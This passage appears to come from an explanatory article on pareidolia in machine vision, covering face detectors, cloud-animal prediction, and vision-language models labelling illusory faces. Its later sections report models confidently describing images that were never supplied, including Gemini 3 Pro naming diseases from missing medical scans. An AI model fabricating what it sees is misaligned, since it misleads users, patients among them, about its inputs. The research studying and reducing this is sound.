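In a test of the prediction, 14 people looked at noise pictures that ranged from a few soft blobs to fine static, and counted the human and animal faces they saw. They reported the most faces at a medium level of detail, where the further-trained detectors also detected the most.

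This similarity has been measured, but it isn't strong evidence that people and detectors work alike. The formula predicts a peak for almost any system that detects certain parts in certain places. The Viola-Jones detector, an older program that uses simple patterns of light and dark, also has a peak.

The result shows that a detector can report faces in noise even when it's free to report nothing. A forced choice can't explain those detections, so they must come from the features and the confidence threshold, which the researchers set quite low, at 10%.

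### Animals in clouds

Faces have a fairly standard layout, but a cloud can resemble a sheep in many different ways. Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026), in *Diamonds in the Sky*, tried to predict which animals people would see in 250 clouds from 50 photographs of the sky. CLIP and OneFormer, a model that recognises and outlines objects, found no animals in the original clouds. (CLIP can give this result only with a non-animal label or a threshold.)

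DeepDream turned clouds into animals by strengthening whatever a layer already responded to. Horovicz and colleagues instead choose the animal first, and measure how much the cloud has to change before OneFormer recognises it:

1. An image generator changes the cloud $S$ into a picture $M$ of one of nine animals, such as a horse, without changing the surrounding sky.
2. If OneFormer recognises the animal and it fills at least half of the cloud, the method blends the two pictures, $(1 - \alpha) S + \alpha M$.
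3. It finds the smallest $\alpha$ at which OneFormer's score for the animal passes 0.8.
4. It predicts that people will see the animal if this blend is still similar enough to the original cloud.

The method made 2,250 altered pictures. OneFormer recognised the intended animal in 270 of them, and 60 passed every test, from 23 different clouds.

In a survey with 304 responses, people chose from the same nine animals or reported none. They reported no animal 54% of the time, which also counts against the idea that people always see something, although they had no way to report anything outside the list, such as a dragon. The method predicted 28% of the animals that people reported (its recall), and 11% of its predictions matched a person's answer (its precision).

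Horovicz and colleagues compare these results with flipping a coin for every animal, and give the coin a recall of 7%. But a fair coin would pick about half of the animals that people saw, so its recall should be about 50%, higher than the method's. A better comparison is random guessing that predicts animals as often as the method does. Based on the counts in the paper, this would have a recall of about 17% and a precision of about 6.5%. The method is therefore about 1.6 times as good as chance, a real but modest success.

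People then watched a short video in which the cloud turned into the predicted animal and back, and answered again about the original cloud. Answers matching the method's prediction rose from 49 to 138, while reports of other animals fell from 129 to 111. The video clearly affected the answers, but some people may have reported the animal because they had just seen it in the video, not because they now saw it in the cloud.

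### What kind of face is this?

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, can describe a picture freely, but a question can also restrict them to a list of answers. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, cut the illusory faces out of Hamilton's pictures and asked several models to classify them as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other.

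RetinaFace accepted 1.1% of these crops as faces. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, two small open vision-language models, gave 81% and 88% of them one of the four face labels. Both models could have answered "other", so the detector's option to reject a crop doesn't fully explain the difference. The question described the first four categories as kinds of face, which probably made those answers more likely.

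To check whether the answers depended on the face-like arrangement, Chen and colleagues took 400 crops that the annotator had judged not to look human and compared them with three controls. One was a piece of background from the same photograph. Another cut the crop into 64 tiles and shuffled them, and the last replaced it with a plain patch of its average colour. The table shows how often each model answered "human":

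| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have almost the same results in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5's answers depend on the arrangement. Without the controls, it would have been easy to conclude that both models see faces in things much as people do.

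Chen and colleagues conclude that for some models "a face is a human face by default". LLaVA-1.5 fits this description best. The comparison with people is limited, however, because Hamilton's labels came from a single annotator, and another person might have called some of the same faces human.

CLIP's results follow from how it matches pictures to text. Its text for "other" was "none of the above", which describes nothing visible, so a plain patch is unlikely to match it. Chen and colleagues then described each category in four ways, with phrases for "other" such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face". With these descriptions, the smaller CLIP put 98% of the plain patches and 62% of the shuffled ones in "other" in a test on all 4,536 crops. So a "none of these" label can work for CLIP, but it needs to describe what the unfamiliar pictures look like.

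The wording of the prompt also greatly changed how often LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL labelled images "human", but made little difference to SmolVLM. Given only the five category names, LLaVA-1.5 labelled 11.0% of the illusory faces human. When the prompt also mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include such patterns, it labelled 96.2% of the illusory faces and every plain patch human.

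### Blank patches and missing pictures

A list of categories can't fully explain Qwen2-VL's answers. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to describe 20 of the plain patches in a few words. LLaVA-1.5 described a wall and SmolVLM a solid colour, but Qwen2-VL described a person every time, typically standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same description when there was no picture.

The picture made no difference, so the person, unlike a bird appearing in a photograph of leaves, can't come from weakly activated visual features. The description seems to come from the text side of the model, which has learned what descriptions of pictures usually contain. Earlier tests with random noise also found models that confirmed things that weren't there, but those tests included no comparison without a picture, so it's unclear whether the noise contributed anything.

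Larger models have the same problem when a picture is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about pictures without supplying them. The test had 200 questions in 20 categories, according to The Decoder, and the models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

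When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from medical images that were missing, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis.

These models were among the strongest available when the researchers tested them, but newer ones have since come out. The test also doesn't show how the same models respond to a blank or noisy picture. A model might invent a picture because the question implies there is one, and still correctly describe a grey square when given one. *To See or To Please* (2026) proposes a more useful design for separating these cases, which asks the same question with the original picture, a black one, random noise and an unrelated photograph.

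In a much smaller test, *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions without the pictures. Asked which of four things was visible, GPT-5 with extended reasoning and o4-mini both chose a person's arm, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall. One Qwen model answered "Red and white striped wall", which wasn't one of the options. The prompt asked for a single phrase, which discouraged models from pointing out that the picture was missing. The test had only two questions, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the larger test.

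Training can teach models to decline questions about blank or wrong pictures. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that ten models answered such questions between 45.0% and 88.2% of the time before training, and between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards. The trained models no longer answered from blank pictures. Their remaining errors involved wrong pictures of the right general type, such as a scan unrelated to the question. They also declined some questions that they could have answered from the picture.

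Hein and colleagues found a similar result when they trained small classifiers on noise. The classifiers' confidence fell to the minimum on noise but hardly changed on unrelated photographs. In both cases, errors on obviously empty or strange pictures were much easier to fix than errors on pictures that resemble familiar ones.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Lin and colleagues apply the word "pareidolic" to networks that have no labels and produce no text. Two of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3, turn each small patch of a picture into a list of features. When the picture was white noise, the strongest patterns in the features formed smooth waves or grids across it, even though neighbouring patches of white noise are unrelated.

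To measure how much of the response was the same for every noise picture, the researchers used eight of them and computed

$$\kappa = \frac{\left\langle \bar{R}_{1\text{–}4}, \, \bar{R}_{5\text{–}8} \right\rangle}{\frac{1}{8} \sum_{i=1}^{8} \lVert R_i \rVert^2}$$

$R_i$ is the table of all patch features for noise picture $i$, after subtracting their average, and the two $\bar{R}$s are the averages of $R_i$ over the first four pictures and the last four. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. $\kappa$ is 1 if the network responds identically to every picture and about 0 if nothing recurs. $\kappa$ was high for DINOv2 and DINOv3 but low for their predecessor, DINO.

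The likely cause is training the network to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Lin and colleagues trained transformers on the same data with and without this task, and the patterns stayed strong up to the last layers only in the transformers trained with it. They compare this to human pareidolia, in which strong expectations outweigh weak evidence.

The comparison with people is only an analogy. The waves don't depict anything, and $\kappa$ is highest when the particular noise makes no difference, as if someone saw the same dragon in every cloud, whatever its shape. The patterns may partly represent where each patch is in the picture, which a transformer also gets as input. Their practical effect is better established. Weakening them made objects in ordinary photographs easier to find from the features, improving results by up to 31.7 percentage points on one test.

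Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, compared the human brain and networks more directly. They used magnetic recordings of brain activity from 22 people viewing 96 pictures: 32 real faces, 32 objects with illusory faces and 32 similar objects without them. For each of the 4,560 pairs of pictures, they calculated how much the brain's responses to the two pictures differed and how much a network's did, then correlated the two sets of differences.

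They did this for five networks of the same design that had trained on different tasks. They also gave each network a new last layer with only two labels, "face" and "object", and covered parts of the illusory faces to see which parts mattered. The last column shows how much of the eye area counted as evidence for "face":

| Training task | Highest correlation with the brain | Eye area supporting "face" |
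|---|---|---|
| Name objects and identify individual people | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Name objects | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Name objects and detect faces | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Identify individual people | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Identify individual people and detect objects | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Gupta and Dobs had expected networks trained both to name objects and to identify people to match the brain best, but networks trained only to name objects did just as well. The correlations cover all the pictures, so they partly reflect how the brain and the networks separate real faces from ordinary objects.

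The evidence for the combination is that only this network relied mainly on the eyes, which earlier research suggests are the most important part for people too. The article's summary overstates this by saying that only this network relied on face-like features, when three of the others used the mouth area almost as much as it did. The maps also don't show how often a network would call a socket a face, because the two-label layer forces a choice and the researchers mapped the evidence for both labels on every picture.

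In the brain recordings, the response to illusory faces was most similar to the response to real faces about 165 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and most similar to the response to ordinary objects at about 255 milliseconds. This fits the common experience of noticing a face in a socket and still knowing that it's a socket. But in the networks trained to name objects, both similarities peaked in roughly the same late layers. Gupta and Dobs suggest that the brain's later response depends on feedback from later processing stages to earlier ones, which their networks don't have.
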